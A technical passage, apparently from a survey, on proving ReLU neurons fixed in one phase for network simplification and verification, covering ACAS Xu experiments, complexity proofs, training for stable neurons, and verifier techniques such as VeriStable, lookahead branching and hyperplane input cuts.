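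The third step was too slow to run on every box. An average box had about 15 candidates left for Marabou, and checking them could take up to 60 hours. Checking all the boxes would take more than 200 years of solver time in the worst case, so Lahav and Katz ran the full procedure on 50 randomly chosen boxes.

### Which step found what

In the sampled boxes, 70.2% of neurons were fixed on average. The steps contributed as follows:

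| Result | Share of all neurons | Neurons out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds proved the neuron fixed | 68.5% | 206 |
| Simulation showed that it changes phase | 26.4% | 79 |
| Marabou proved it fixed | 1.7% | 5 |
| No proof that it is fixed | 3.4% | 10 |

The 68.5% must be a share of all neurons, although the paper describes it as a share of the phase-redundant neurons that were removed. It and Marabou's 1.7%, which is also a share of all neurons, add up to the paper's total of 70.2% for fixed neurons. The paper also reports that 31.5% of neurons were still candidates after the first step, which leaves 68.5%. The slides likewise give the 67.3% for the full set of boxes as a share of all neurons.

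Bounds, which take little computation, found 98% of the fixed neurons, and the Marabou verifier found the other 2%. Before the correction, the figure for bounds was 68.5%, which would have left nearly a third of the fixed neurons for Marabou to find.

Later work often stops after the step that takes little compute. For example, *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* removes the inactive neurons that α-CROWN bounds identify, but doesn't search for the rest.

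Slicing also raised the share of fixed neurons that were always active, from roughly 4% on the whole domain to about 21% in the boxes. A tool that looked only for dead neurons would have missed about 44 fixed neurons per box.

### Removing more than the fixed neurons

Lahav and Katz then looked for neurons that do change phase but never affect which advice the network gives. These made up another 12.3% of neurons and brought the average removed to 82.5%. Marabou timed out on a further 7.2%, so running it without a time limit could have raised the total to at most 89.7%. The remaining 10.3% couldn't be removed under any of the conditions they tested.

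The 82.5% is less certain than the 70.2%. The paper says the group removal found an additional 24.6% of neurons in the 75% of boxes where it worked. If that is also a share of all neurons, the average over all the boxes should be at least 18%, not 12.3%. The paper doesn't reconcile the two figures. The sample size is also in some doubt, because the caption to the chart of these results says 10 boxes while the text and the slides say 50.

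Individual boxes varied widely around the average. The procedure removed every hidden neuron in some boxes, leaving a linear function of the five inputs, but only 58% of them in another. Lahav and Katz conclude that the network computes a simpler function in some parts of its domain than in others. Dividing each input's range into eight equal parts doesn't account for this, and they suggest looking for smarter ways to divide the domain.

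The simplified version takes much more storage than the original network. It consists of 32,768 small networks, one for each box, and the program has to pick the right one for each input. Even if every box had collapsed to a linear function, each would still need 25 weights and 5 biases, for a total of about 980,000 numbers, some 75 times as many as in the original. Lahav and Katz recommend the method where memory is plentiful and speed is crucial. It is less suited to ACAS Xu, whose developers turned to neural networks to save memory.

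### The domain mattered more than the solver

The timeouts can't explain the gap between 4% and 70%. On the whole domain, a perfect solver could have raised the share of dead neurons from 4.0% to at most 7.8%. In the sampled boxes, about 55% of neurons were always inactive, and 10-second bounds found nearly all of the fixed neurons. Four-hour queries added 1.7 percentage points, and a perfect solver could have added at most another 3.4.

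The 7.8% is an average over 45 networks and the 55% comes from one, but the difference is far too large for that to matter much. No network had more than 29 neurons proved dead, while an average box had more than 160 that were always inactive.

The 70% doesn't mean that most of the network is redundant, because different neurons are fixed in different boxes.

Verifiers have improved a great deal since these experiments. A modern one would probably settle many of the 519 phase queries that timed out, though no rerun seems to have been published. Even with a modern verifier, the share of neurons found to be dead could not exceed 7.8%.

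It is unclear how far the results apply to other networks, because these 45 are not typical, although *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) calls them the most widely used reference implementation in the literature. They have only five inputs, and their designers kept them small, which may have left fewer neurons to remove. With hundreds of inputs, cutting every input's range would produce far too many boxes.

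The 50 sampled boxes are 0.15% of the total, but they look representative for phases because the first step fixed 68.5% of neurons in the sample and 67.3% across all boxes. No such comparison exists for the later steps, which all relied on one verifier.

### Phase searches on other networks

Experiments on image classifiers also suggest that a stronger method adds little once the domain is small. The researchers behind *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* looked for fixed neurons when each pixel could change only slightly from a given image. They compared CROWN bounds with the tighter α-CROWN bounds. These are three of their 12 networks:

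| Network | ReLUs at the start | Left after CROWN | Left after α-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,536 | 992 (0.14 seconds) | 901 (3.1 seconds) |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 48,064 | 3,251 (0.32 seconds) | 3,230 (5.0 seconds) |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 14,436 | 7,607 (0.64 seconds) | 7,449 (11 seconds) |

The tighter bounds cut the smallest network by a further 9%, but the others by only about 1% to 3%. Computing them took 6 to 22 times as long and ran out of memory on the largest network. The researchers used plain CROWN for the rest of their experiments.

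These results still come from bounds rather than complete searches, so some of the remaining neurons may be fixed too. In the table, the large convolutional network kept 7% of its ReLUs, while the fully connected one kept 65%. The networks differ in both architecture and training, so we can't tell which caused the gap.

Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam (2020), in *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks*, isolated the effect of training. They trained small MNIST classifiers with two hidden layers and used a MILP solver to search for fixed neurons over every possible image. Some of the networks had an ℓ1 penalty during training, which adds the sizes of the weights to the quantity that training minimises. These are the averages over 31 networks for each setting, with 100 neurons per layer:

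| ℓ1 penalty | Accuracy | Always inactive | Always active | Fixed in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.00% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.0001 | 98.14% | 14.9% | 14.6% | 29.4% |
| 0.0005 | 97.14% | 30.8% | 46.7% | 77.5% |

Without the penalty, the queries found no fixed neurons, and the same was true of narrower networks with 25 or 50 neurons per layer. These results cover 93 networks and 10,850 neurons. A faster solver would not have changed them, since runs on the widest networks took less than seven minutes on average.

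Serra and colleagues observe that the penalty makes a neuron's weights orders of magnitude smaller than its bias. The inputs then change the pre-activation too little to move it across zero, so the sign of the bias determines the phase. A mild penalty improved accuracy slightly, while the strong one reduced it by just under one percentage point.

All the compression came from deleting inactive neurons, even though the strong penalty produced more always-active neurons than inactive ones. The method couldn't merge any active neurons because their weight vectors were never linearly dependent. This is why a network can have 77.5% of its neurons fixed and shrink by only 30.8%.

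In their 2021 study, Serra and colleagues also timed their method on the smaller MNIST domain, which limits the sum of the pixels to the range found in the real images. Among the runs that finished within the time limit on both domains, 69.6% were faster on the smaller one, and the geometric mean time fell by 17.7%. The gain is modest, but the restriction is loose, since any individual pixel can still take any value from 0 to 1.

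## Why the queries become too hard on large networks

An ACAS Xu network has only 300 ReLUs, yet nearly half of the queries that Gokulanathan and colleagues sent to Marabou timed out. Solvers have improved since, but larger networks present two obstacles that faster code alone won't remove. Some phase queries encode logic problems that no known method can always solve quickly. Queries on trained networks are rarely that hard, but they can still leave a solver with too many undecided neurons over too wide a domain.

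### Turning a logic puzzle into a network

The puzzle is 3-SAT. It gives a list of clauses, each joining three variables or negated variables with "or", and asks whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. 3-SAT is NP-complete. This means that a proposed solution is easy to check, and that a fast method for 3-SAT would give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are easy to check. ("Fast" here means polynomial time, where the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.)

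In the appendix to their paper, Katz and colleagues translate any 3-SAT formula into a ReLU network and a query with the same answer. A verifier that answered every query quickly would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly too. They represent true as 1 and false as 0, and build the network from small pieces called gadgets:

- **Negation:** 1 − x.
- **OR:** 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃), where the q's are the clause's three literals.
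- **AND:** the sum of the m clause outputs, which the query requires to equal m.

For the clause "A or not B or C", the negation gadget supplies 1 − b, so the OR gadget outputs 1 − ReLU(b − a − c). At a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0, the clause is false and the output is 0. At a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1, all three literals are true, and the output is still 1. Without the ReLU, the gadget would output 3, and the surplus could offset the 0 from a false clause elsewhere in the sum.

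This works if every input is 0 or 1, but a network's inputs can take any value in between. If they are all 0.5, every literal is also 0.5, negated or not, so each clause's literals add up to 1.5 and every OR gadget outputs 1. The query would then be SAT for every formula, including those with no solution.

Katz and colleagues try to prevent this with another gadget for each input,

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε),

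where ε is very small. They require its output to lie between 0 and ε, which is meant to force x close to 0 or 1. But at x = 0.5 both terms are zero, so the gadget lets that value through. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, point out the error and replace the gadget with

ReLU(0.5 − x) + ReLU(x − 0.5) − 0.5,

which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1.

Sälzer and Lange also repair the other half of the proof, which has to show that a SAT answer is easy to check. Katz and colleagues use the input itself as the evidence, but they don't rule out that every suitable input has an enormous number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of phases, one for each ReLU. Given the phases, a linear program either finds a suitable input or shows that none exists. If any exist, there is one with a reasonable number of digits. Verification is therefore NP-complete, as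 Katz and colleagues claimed, even though their proof was flawed.

### A single neuron in the second layer

If we cut a network off at a neuron, that neuron's pre-activation becomes the output, so a phase query is a query about a network's output. Its worst-case difficulty depends on the neuron's layer. For a first-layer neuron, the centre-and-radius formula gives the exact pre-activation range on a box, and two linear programs give it on any other domain defined by linear constraints.

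In the second layer the problem is already NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange announced the result for networks with one hidden layer in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021). In the 2022 version, a formula with n variables and m clauses becomes a network with 2n + m ReLUs, inputs between 0 and 1, and the output

f = Σ [ReLU(0.5 − xᵢ) + ReLU(xᵢ − 0.5)] − Σ ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃).

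The left-hand sum, over the variables, is at most n/2 and reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1. The right-hand sum, over the clauses, is never negative, and at such inputs it is zero only if every clause is true. So f can equal n/2 if and only if the formula has a solution.

For a phase query, the pre-activation has to cross zero and not just touch it. We can arrange this by giving a second-layer neuron the pre-activation

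z = f − n/2 + 0.5.

If the formula has a solution, z reaches 0.5 and the neuron can be active. If it has none, z never rises above −0.5. To see why, take any input and round each xᵢ to the nearer of 0 and 1. The rounded input is a true-or-false assignment, so it makes at least one clause false. Let s be the total distance that rounding moved that clause's three variables. Before rounding, those variables were s away from 0 or 1, which lowers the left-hand sum by at least s. The clause's literals were worth only s in total, so its ReLU subtracts at least 1 − s. Altogether f falls short of n/2 by at least 1. (This assumes that each clause has three different variables, which doesn't make 3-SAT any easier.)

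Whatever the formula, the neuron is inactive when every input is 0.5, because z is negative there. It therefore stays in one phase exactly when the formula has no solution. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* had already proved phase queries NP-hard in general, and this construction shows that they are hard even for shallow networks. Letting a solver ignore errors of 0.01 wouldn't make the problem easier. Since z is either at least 0.5 for some input or at most −0.5 for every input, the solver would still have to determine whether the formula has a solution.

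Deciding whether a neuron can be active is NP-complete, while deciding whether it is always inactive is coNP-complete. An input that activates the neuron is an easily checked proof that it can be active, but nobody knows a short proof that works for every neuron that is always inactive. *Hyperlyve* (2026) proves a similar result for deciding whether a network's output is positive everywhere in a region except at the origin. The problem becomes easy given the corners of every region on which the network is linear, but that list can be far too long to write down.

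### Which restrictions help

Sälzer and Lange show that the problem is NP-hard even without peculiar weights. It stays NP-hard if every weight and bias is limited to three values (one negative, one positive and zero). It also stays hard if each ReLU has only one non-zero incoming weight, as long as the network also contains some purely linear neurons.

The queries are easier without ReLUs. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that a query on a network with only linear neurons reduces to a linear program. Sälzer and Lange extend this to networks with a bounded number of ReLUs, because the number of phase combinations is then bounded too, although that bound can still be extremely large.

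Having few inputs also helps, and this is one reason that ACAS Xu is easier than its 300 ReLUs suggest. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, analyse a method that lists every region of the input space on which the network is linear. Each first-layer neuron changes phase along a flat boundary, and 50 such boundaries cut a five-dimensional space into at most 2,369,936 pieces. The next layer can cut each piece into at most that many again. For an ACAS Xu neuron this gives:

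| Layer of the neuron | Phase combinations of earlier ReLUs | Combinations that five inputs can produce, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 10¹⁵ | 2.4 million |
| 3 | about 10³⁰ | 6 × 10¹² |
| 4 | about 10⁴⁵ | 10¹⁹ |
| 5 | about 2 × 10⁶⁰ | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| 6 | about 2 × 10⁷⁵ | 7 × 10³¹ |

Listing regions would be practical for the second layer but infeasible for the sixth. For an image classifier with 784 inputs and 50 first-layer neurons, it would be infeasible even for the second layer, because all 2⁵⁰ combinations of active and inactive first-layer neurons can occur.

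In general, a network with d inputs and h hidden layers of n neurons has on the order of n^(h·d) regions. Ideally, a method's running time would be some function of d multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the network, so that d was no longer in the exponent of n. Froese and colleagues prove that deciding whether a network's output can be positive is W[1]-hard with respect to d, even with one hidden layer. Most researchers believe that no method this fast exists for W[1]-hard problems. If the depth can grow, the problem is NP-hard even with a single input.

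Approximating a network's maximum output to within any multiplicative factor is also NP-hard. So unless P = NP, no fast method for computing bounds can be guaranteed to always produce reasonably tight ones.

### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Researchers used to rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) to estimate how long the hard cases take, because NP-completeness alone doesn't determine this. ETH is the conjecture that for some c > 0 every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case on formulas with n variables. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that ETH is false. The proof gives an algorithm whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, roughly as n·log log n/√(log n). Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another such algorithm, which an internal Claude model discovered.

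Before then, one could argue that phase queries need exponential time. The second-layer construction uses 2n + m ReLUs, and under ETH there are hard formulas in which m is only a constant multiple of n. If 3-SAT took exponential time in n, a phase query would take exponential time in the number of ReLUs. The premise of that argument no longer holds. Froese and colleagues relied on the same premise when, in a September 2026 version of their paper, they called listing the regions "essentially optimal" under ETH. Their W[1]-hardness proofs don't assume ETH, so they still stand.

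The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow stresses, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), that the consequences of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) aren't false just because ETH is. Phase queries might still need exponential time for some other reason, but ETH can no longer be used to argue either way.

The refutation also does not provide a faster verifier. Fortnow explains that the new algorithm applies to 3-SAT and its relatives with longer clauses, not to NP problems in general. For example, it does not improve on existing algorithms for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Translating a phase query would probably also add too many, since the formula would have to encode the network's arithmetic digit by digit.

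The algorithm isn't practical even for 3-SAT. Using the parameters in OpenAI's paper, Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) predicts that no version will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the method behind modern SAT solvers and NeuralSAT.

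P versus NP remains open. In December 2026, Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* called it the biggest open problem in mathematics and advised readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. If P = NP, a polynomial-time method for phase queries exists. If not, every complete verifier will take more than polynomial time on some networks, even if it is fast on the rest.

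### What goes wrong on trained networks

A worst-case theorem is weak evidence of how hard the queries will be on a particular trained network. Collision-avoidance controllers such as ACAS Xu are not designed to encode logic puzzles, and Reluplex had to explore only a tiny part of the possible search tree on ACAS Xu. In practice, four things make the queries harder as networks grow, and they make one another worse.

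If the bounds leave U neurons undecided, up to 2ᵁ combinations of phases remain, or about 10³⁰ for a hundred neurons. Good bounds let the solver discard most of these in large groups. But if the bounds are slightly too loose to close a branch, the solver has to split it again, and if this happens throughout the tree, each extra level doubles the work.

*An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* reports that interval bounds typically grow exponentially with the number of layers. For example, suppose every neuron has no bias and 50 incoming weights, half of them 0.1 and half −0.1. If one layer's pre-activations lie between −r and r, its outputs lie between 0 and r. Interval arithmetic then bounds the next layer's pre-activations between −2.5r and 2.5r, because it assumes that all the positively weighted inputs can equal r while all the negatively weighted ones equal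 0, and vice versa. After five such steps, the interval is about 98 times as wide, even if the true values haven't grown.

The intervals that bound each neuron's input widen with depth. Wide intervals nearly always include zero, so they leave the phase of neurons in late layers undecided. Linear relaxations slow the widening but don't stop it. They also represent each undecided neuron with a triangle instead of an exact line, which loosens the bounds in the next layer.

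The standard test, as Serra and colleagues describe it, requires solving two optimisation problems for each neuron. The largest classifier that REDNet reduced has 286,820 ReLUs, so it needs 573,640 problems. At one second each, they would take nearly a week on one machine. At four hours each, the time limit in the ACAS Xu studies, they would take about 260 years. Simulation eliminates many of these problems, and several machines can share the rest, but the neurons left after simulation tend to be the difficult ones.

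**The width of the domain.** Making the input ranges ten times wider made one Reluplex proof take about 2,400 times as long. The obvious remedy is to cut the domain into small boxes, which is how Lahav and Katz raised the share of fixed neurons in ACAS Xu to about 70%. With d inputs, their eight parts per input give 8ᵈ boxes:

| Inputs | Boxes with eight parts per input | Boxes with two parts per input |
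|---|---|---|
| 5 (ACAS Xu) | 32,768 | 32 |
| 10 | about 10⁹ | 1,024 |
| 784 (an MNIST image) | about 10⁷⁰⁸ | about 10²³⁶ |

Splitting the ranges of only a few pixels keeps the number of boxes manageable, but it hardly narrows the domain. If we split the ranges of ten pixels in half, the other 774 can still take any value from 0 to 1 in each box, so most pre-activations can vary almost as much as before.

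### Verifiers that handle millions of parameters

The 2026 verifier competition included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, more than ten thousand times as many as an ACAS Xu network. If a verifier can prove something about a network that large, one might expect it to handle a query about a single neuron too.

The difficulty of a query depends mostly on its input domain. Queries about large classifiers usually ask whether a small change to one given image can change its label. In such a small region, quickly computed bounds settle the phases of most neurons before any search begins. Only about 2.5% of the ReLUs stayed undecided in the classifier that Tjeng and colleagues tested, and about the same share in the largest one that REDNet reduced. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how hard the query is, because the solver searches only over the undecided neurons.

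Few or no neurons may be fixed over the whole domain, even if many are fixed over small regions. Serra and colleagues found no neurons that were fixed over every possible MNIST image in small networks trained without a weight penalty. The comparison is only rough, because the experiments on small regions used different networks. But on a single network, Tjeng and colleagues' searches took about 700 times as long when the bounds had to cover all valid images.

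For images, many local proofs can't add up to one for the whole domain, because together they cover almost none of it. If each pixel can move by 0.1 in either direction, the region around an image spans at most a fifth of each pixel's range, so it fills at most 0.2⁷⁸⁴ (about 10⁻⁵⁴⁸) of the domain's volume. Proofs around all 60,000 MNIST training images would cover less than one part in 10⁵⁴³. A neuron that is inactive in every one of these regions might still be active almost everywhere else.

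An engineer may reasonably care only about realistic images, since almost all other inputs are random noise. The claim then needs a domain that describes realistic images, and nobody has an exact description of one. Serra and colleagues tried limiting the sum of the pixels, which is a small step in this direction but still admits a great deal of noise.

ACAS Xu provides better evidence of progress on wide domains. Reluplex timed out on property 7, which covers nearly the whole space of encounters, but three tools in the 2026 competition solved it in under two minutes. So a large domain alone doesn't make a query too hard. But this network has only five inputs and 300 ReLUs, so we can't infer what would happen with hundreds of inputs. A phase query about a late-layer neuron in a large classifier, over every possible image, would be a much better test.

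### Training networks to have more fixed neurons

One way to make verification easier is to train networks with fewer unfixed neurons. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* traces this idea to Xiao and colleagues, who in 2019 added two penalties during training. One was an ℓ1 penalty on the size of the weights, and the other, which they called ReLU stability regularisation, directly encourages neurons whose phase is known in advance. According to the 2025 analysis, the approach speeds up verification significantly.

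The penalty can use the lower and upper bounds, l and u, on each neuron's pre-activation. A neuron is undecided when l is negative and u is positive, which makes their product negative. Training that increases this product moves one of the bounds towards zero, and once both bounds are on the same side of zero, the neuron is fixed in one phase. For a neuron with l = −0.1 and u = 1, a small increase in the bias is enough. This method needs bounds for every neuron throughout training, so they have to be quick to compute, and such bounds are loose in deep networks. Training may then have to move a neuron's pre-activation further from zero than its true range requires.

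Fixing neurons can also reduce accuracy. A neuron that is fixed over the whole domain computes a linear function there, so if every neuron were fixed, the entire network would be linear. In the MNIST experiments by Serra and colleagues, the mild ℓ1 penalty did not reduce accuracy, while the strong one, which fixed more than three quarters of the neurons, reduced it by just under one percentage point. The drop in accuracy might well be larger on a harder task, where the network needs more neurons that can switch phase.

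The 2025 analysis points out that retraining isn't always an option, since someone who receives a finished network has to verify that network. For this case, it proposes rescaling the weights after training, which reduces the large constants in the MILP encoding without changing the network's function. The function stays the same because multiplying a ReLU's pre-activation z by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, and the next layer's weights can cancel the change. However, rescaling can't fix any more neurons in one phase, because multiplying z by a positive number never changes its sign.

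The domain also matters in training. A penalty on bounds near each training image favors neurons that keep one phase around that image, even if the phase differs between images. This makes robustness queries easier but may not help someone remove the neuron. Training for removal would have to use bounds over the whole domain, which are the loosest and push the network most strongly toward being linear.

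## Fixing phases during a verifier's own search

Besides simplifying a network, proving phases can help a verifier shorten the proof of some other property. A case split leaves a smaller set of inputs, on which more neurons stay in one phase, and the verifier never has to split on those neurons while it searches that set. Planet already did this when it inferred phases from its earlier choices, but later verifiers put much more work into it.

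Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, give a small example. The inputs are u, between −1 and 1, and v, between 0 and 1. Two ReLUs have pre-activations

p = 2u and q = u − v.

Suppose the verifier splits on p's neuron. In the inactive case, u is at most 0, so q can't be positive and the second neuron must be inactive too. In the active case, q can still have either sign.

Splitting on q's neuron first leaves p's phase open in only one of the two cases, not in both as Swisa and Katz say. If q's neuron is active, then u ≥ v ≥ 0, so p's neuron must be active as well. Whenever "p inactive" forces "q inactive", "q active" also forces "p active". A verifier finds this only if it uses the assumption q ≥ 0 to tighten its bounds on u. Interval arithmetic that starts from the original box puts p between −2 and 2, which leaves its phase open.

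Fixing a neuron's phase removes the most leaves near the top of the search tree. With 20 undecided neurons, the full tree has about a million leaves, and fixing one neuron at the root removes half of them, while fixing one when only two neurons are left undecided removes two leaves.

### Testing neurons as the search goes on

VeriStable, which Duong and colleagues built in 2024 by extending NeuralSAT, actively looks for neurons to fix. At selected points in the search, it does the following:

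1. It builds a MILP from the network, the property and the phases assumed so far. Linear bound propagation supplies the bounds on each neuron.
2. It ranks the undecided neurons by how close either of their bounds is to zero, and keeps the first 64.
3. For each of these neurons, it tightens the bound nearer to zero. If that doesn't settle the phase, it tightens the other one.

In the paper's worked example, tightening raises one neuron's lower bound from −0.16 to 0, so the neuron is active. Another neuron's bounds shrink from [−0.42, 0.16] to [−0.3, 0.09], but it remains undecided.

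This ranking often favours neurons that would make poor splits. For example, Marabou's polarity rule would avoid splitting on a neuron with bounds −0.1 and 1, but that neuron is a good candidate for a test because raising its lower bound slightly may be enough to prove that it is always active.

A MILP for the whole problem would often be too hard to solve, but here the assumed phases have already removed some of the binary variables. If the solver doesn't finish, the verifier can still continue with the bounds it has.

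Duong and colleagues measured the effect on 51 hard robustness queries about MNIST classifiers, with a limit of 900 seconds each. Timeouts count as 900 seconds in the averages:

| Version | Queries solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 867 seconds |
| With phase tests | 6 | 833 seconds |
| With parallel search | 14 | 713 seconds |
| With parallel search and restarts | 17 | 741 seconds |
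| With parallel search and phase tests | 38 | 431 seconds |
| With all three | 48 | 330 seconds |

The phase tests added only two solved queries on their own, but 24 when the verifier was already using parallel search. Duong and colleagues explain that parallel search processes a large batch of subproblems at once, and the tests narrow the search tree, so each batch covers more of it.

The total of 48 out of 51 overstates how well VeriStable did on hard queries. The researchers began with 608 queries and discarded any that either of two leading verifiers could solve within 200 seconds, which left 90. They then excluded 39 that no verifier in the study could solve. VeriStable therefore solved 48 of 90 hard queries, though the exclusion doesn't affect the differences between the rows.

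The gains were also uneven. On an older set of fully connected MNIST networks, VeriStable proved 55 properties and NeuralSAT proved 36. The difference was much smaller on ACAS Xu, where VeriStable proved 139 and NeuralSAT 137, and on a set of CIFAR-10 networks, where VeriStable proved 149 and NeuralSAT 148. These figures are from 2024, and verifiers have improved since.

The tests took up a noticeable share of the running time, and a typical round fixed only a small percentage of the neurons, though this varied widely. The tests worked better early in the search than later. Duong and colleagues credit their ranking for this, but another reason may be that the early rounds fix the easy neurons and leave the hard ones.

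### Phases that hold in both halves of a split

VeriStable tests a neuron by optimising its bounds directly. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis et al., 2026) fixes phases as a by-product of choosing where to split.

Most verifiers choose a split with a quick formula. Lookahead tries several splits, measures what each achieves, and only then commits to one. In the Marabou version, the verifier does this for the top five levels of the search. It picks ten undecided neurons and simulates both phases of each, with one further split inside each phase, recalculating bounds as it goes. It then counts the neurons that became fixed. If a split fixes m neurons in one case and n in the other, its score is

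mn/(m + n + 1).

The score is higher when the fixed neurons are split evenly between the two sides. Fixing five neurons on each side scores about 2.3, while fixing nine on one side and one on the other scores about 0.8.

The simulations also produce bounds on all the other neurons. If the smaller of a neuron's lower bounds from the two cases, or the larger of its upper bounds, proves which phase the neuron is in, the verifier can keep that phase fixed after it discards the simulated split.

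The linear relaxation couldn't settle the phase of neuron b in the earlier network, but a simulated split on h₁ can. It gives b = 0.25 in both cases, so b is active, and this time no query about b was needed.

(The theorem in the paper combines the bounds correctly, but its proof sketch takes the *larger* of the two lower bounds. With lower bounds of 0.2 and −0.1, that would wrongly fix the neuron as active.)

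Davis and colleagues ran Marabou with and without phase fixing on two benchmarks. NN4Sys has 120 queries about networks used in computer systems, and NAP has 235 queries about regions defined by patterns of active neurons. The average times cover only solved queries:

| Version | NN4Sys solved | NN4Sys average | NAP solved | NAP average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lookahead | 80 | 127.1 seconds | 30 | 29.0 seconds |
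| Lookahead without phase fixing | 80 | 147.6 seconds | 47 | 3.3 seconds |
| Lookahead with phase fixing | 80 | 114.9 seconds | 47 | 3.7 seconds |

On NN4Sys, phase fixing cut the average time by 22%. Without it, lookahead was slower than the ordinary rule. The other lookahead settings tested there, all with phase fixing, averaged between 118 and 125 seconds, so phase fixing changed the time more than tuning did. On NAP, phase fixing made almost no difference, so the 17 extra solved queries must have come from better splits.

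Lookahead saves time only when the search is long. It increased the time for one easy NAP query from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds, nearly all of it spent on simulations. On a hard NN4Sys query, it cut the time from 538 to 66 seconds, including seven seconds of simulations.

### Whether CROWN bounds make this unsound

Davis and colleagues also added lookahead to α-β-CROWN, but without phase fixing. They state that phase fixing isn't sound with CROWN or α-CROWN bounds, because these bounds can loosen when the bounds on earlier neurons tighten.

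This loosening does occur. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) describes how CROWN bounds the output y of an undecided ReLU from below. If the pre-activation z has lower bound l and upper bound u, CROWN uses y ≥ z when u ≥ |l| and y ≥ 0 otherwise. Suppose z = x, where x lies between −1 and 0.9, and a later neuron has pre-activation y + 0.5. CROWN uses y ≥ 0, so the later neuron's pre-activation is at least 0.5 and the neuron is proved active.

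Suppose a split now raises the lower limit of x to −0.8. The upper bound is then further from zero than the lower bound, so CROWN switches to y ≥ z. That allows y to be as low as −0.8, and the later neuron's lower bound drops to −0.3. The later neuron is undecided again, even though the range of x is narrower than before.

If Davis and colleagues are right, a verifier that combined such bounds could fix a neuron in the wrong phase. Their theorem states that the combined bounds are never worse than the bounds before the split. This doesn't hold with CROWN, so the theorem as stated doesn't apply.

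But the conclusion about phases doesn't depend on that promise, because it needs only a valid bound in each of two cases that together cover every input. CROWN's bounds are valid whichever line it chooses. α-CROWN's are valid too, because any weighted average of valid lower bounds is itself valid, as *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) points out. In the example, −0.3 is a loose lower bound but still valid. A loose bound can leave a fixed neuron undecided, but it can't put the neuron in the wrong phase.

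*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* has a rule of the same form for merging bounds from two branches, and its proof assumes only that each bound is valid in its own branch.

On this second reading, looser bounds can reduce the benefit of phase fixing but don't make it invalid. A verifier can easily avoid this loss by keeping the old bound whenever the new one is looser. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, do this in their implementation of α-CROWN. They warn that looser bounds on hidden neurons can otherwise cascade, as more neurons become undecided and need relaxations of their own. In the example, the later neuron would keep its bound of 0.5 and stay active.

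The second reading seems right, unless α-β-CROWN has some other feature that causes trouble. Davis and colleagues give no example of a wrongly fixed neuron, and none of their experiments could have produced one, because they left the feature out.

Running time is a better reason to leave it out. *Clip-and-Verify* reports that existing verifiers calculate the bounds on hidden neurons once, at the start, and then improve only the output bounds. The 2021 paper on Lagrangian decomposition does the same, because updating the hidden bounds can take thousands of calculations per subproblem. Phase fixing would need new hidden bounds for every simulated case. In a *Clip-and-Verify* example with three hidden layers, a full recalculation can take 10 seconds per subproblem, while shrinking the input box and reusing the stored linear functions takes 0.3 seconds. That faster update might make phase fixing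 practical in α-β-CROWN, but neither paper tests the combination.

Even without phase fixing, lookahead made α-β-CROWN 15% to 24% faster on average, depending on the benchmark, on UNSAT queries that needed a search.

### Cutting the input space along a neuron's boundary

Some verifiers split the input ranges instead of the phases. Each half is still a box, so ordinary bound propagation works on it. But halving a range may not fix the phase of any particular neuron. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, instead cut the input space where a chosen neuron changes phase.

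Their example is a network that computes the larger of two inputs x and y, both between 0 and 1:

output = ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x).

The task is to prove that the output never exceeds 1. The first ReLU is always active. The second changes phase along the diagonal y = x, and the triangle relaxation gives

output ≤ x + (y − x + 1)/2 = (x + y + 1)/2,

which can reach 1.5.

Halving the input ranges never quite finishes the proof. However often we do it, some box contains the corner x = y = 1. If that box has width r in the x direction and s in the y direction, the relaxation's upper bound there is 1 + rs/(r + s). This gets closer to 1 as the box shrinks but never reaches it. (For a slightly weaker claim, such as an output of at most 1.01, a finite number of halvings would be enough.)

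Splitting the input region once, along the diagonal y = x, is enough to prove the bound. Where y ≥ x, the second ReLU is active and the output is x + (y − x) = y. Where y ≤ x, it is inactive and the output is x. Since x and y are both at most 1, the output is too.

Each half is now a triangle, which is awkward for bound propagation. Hjort and Rezine's tool, DCut, rotates the coordinates so that one axis is perpendicular to the cut, and encloses the triangle in a box along the new axes. The box is larger than the triangle and on its own still gives an upper bound of 1.5. But the analysis shows that the second ReLU is active there. DCut keeps this phase, returns to the original coordinates and propagates the bounds again, which gives y ≤ 1.

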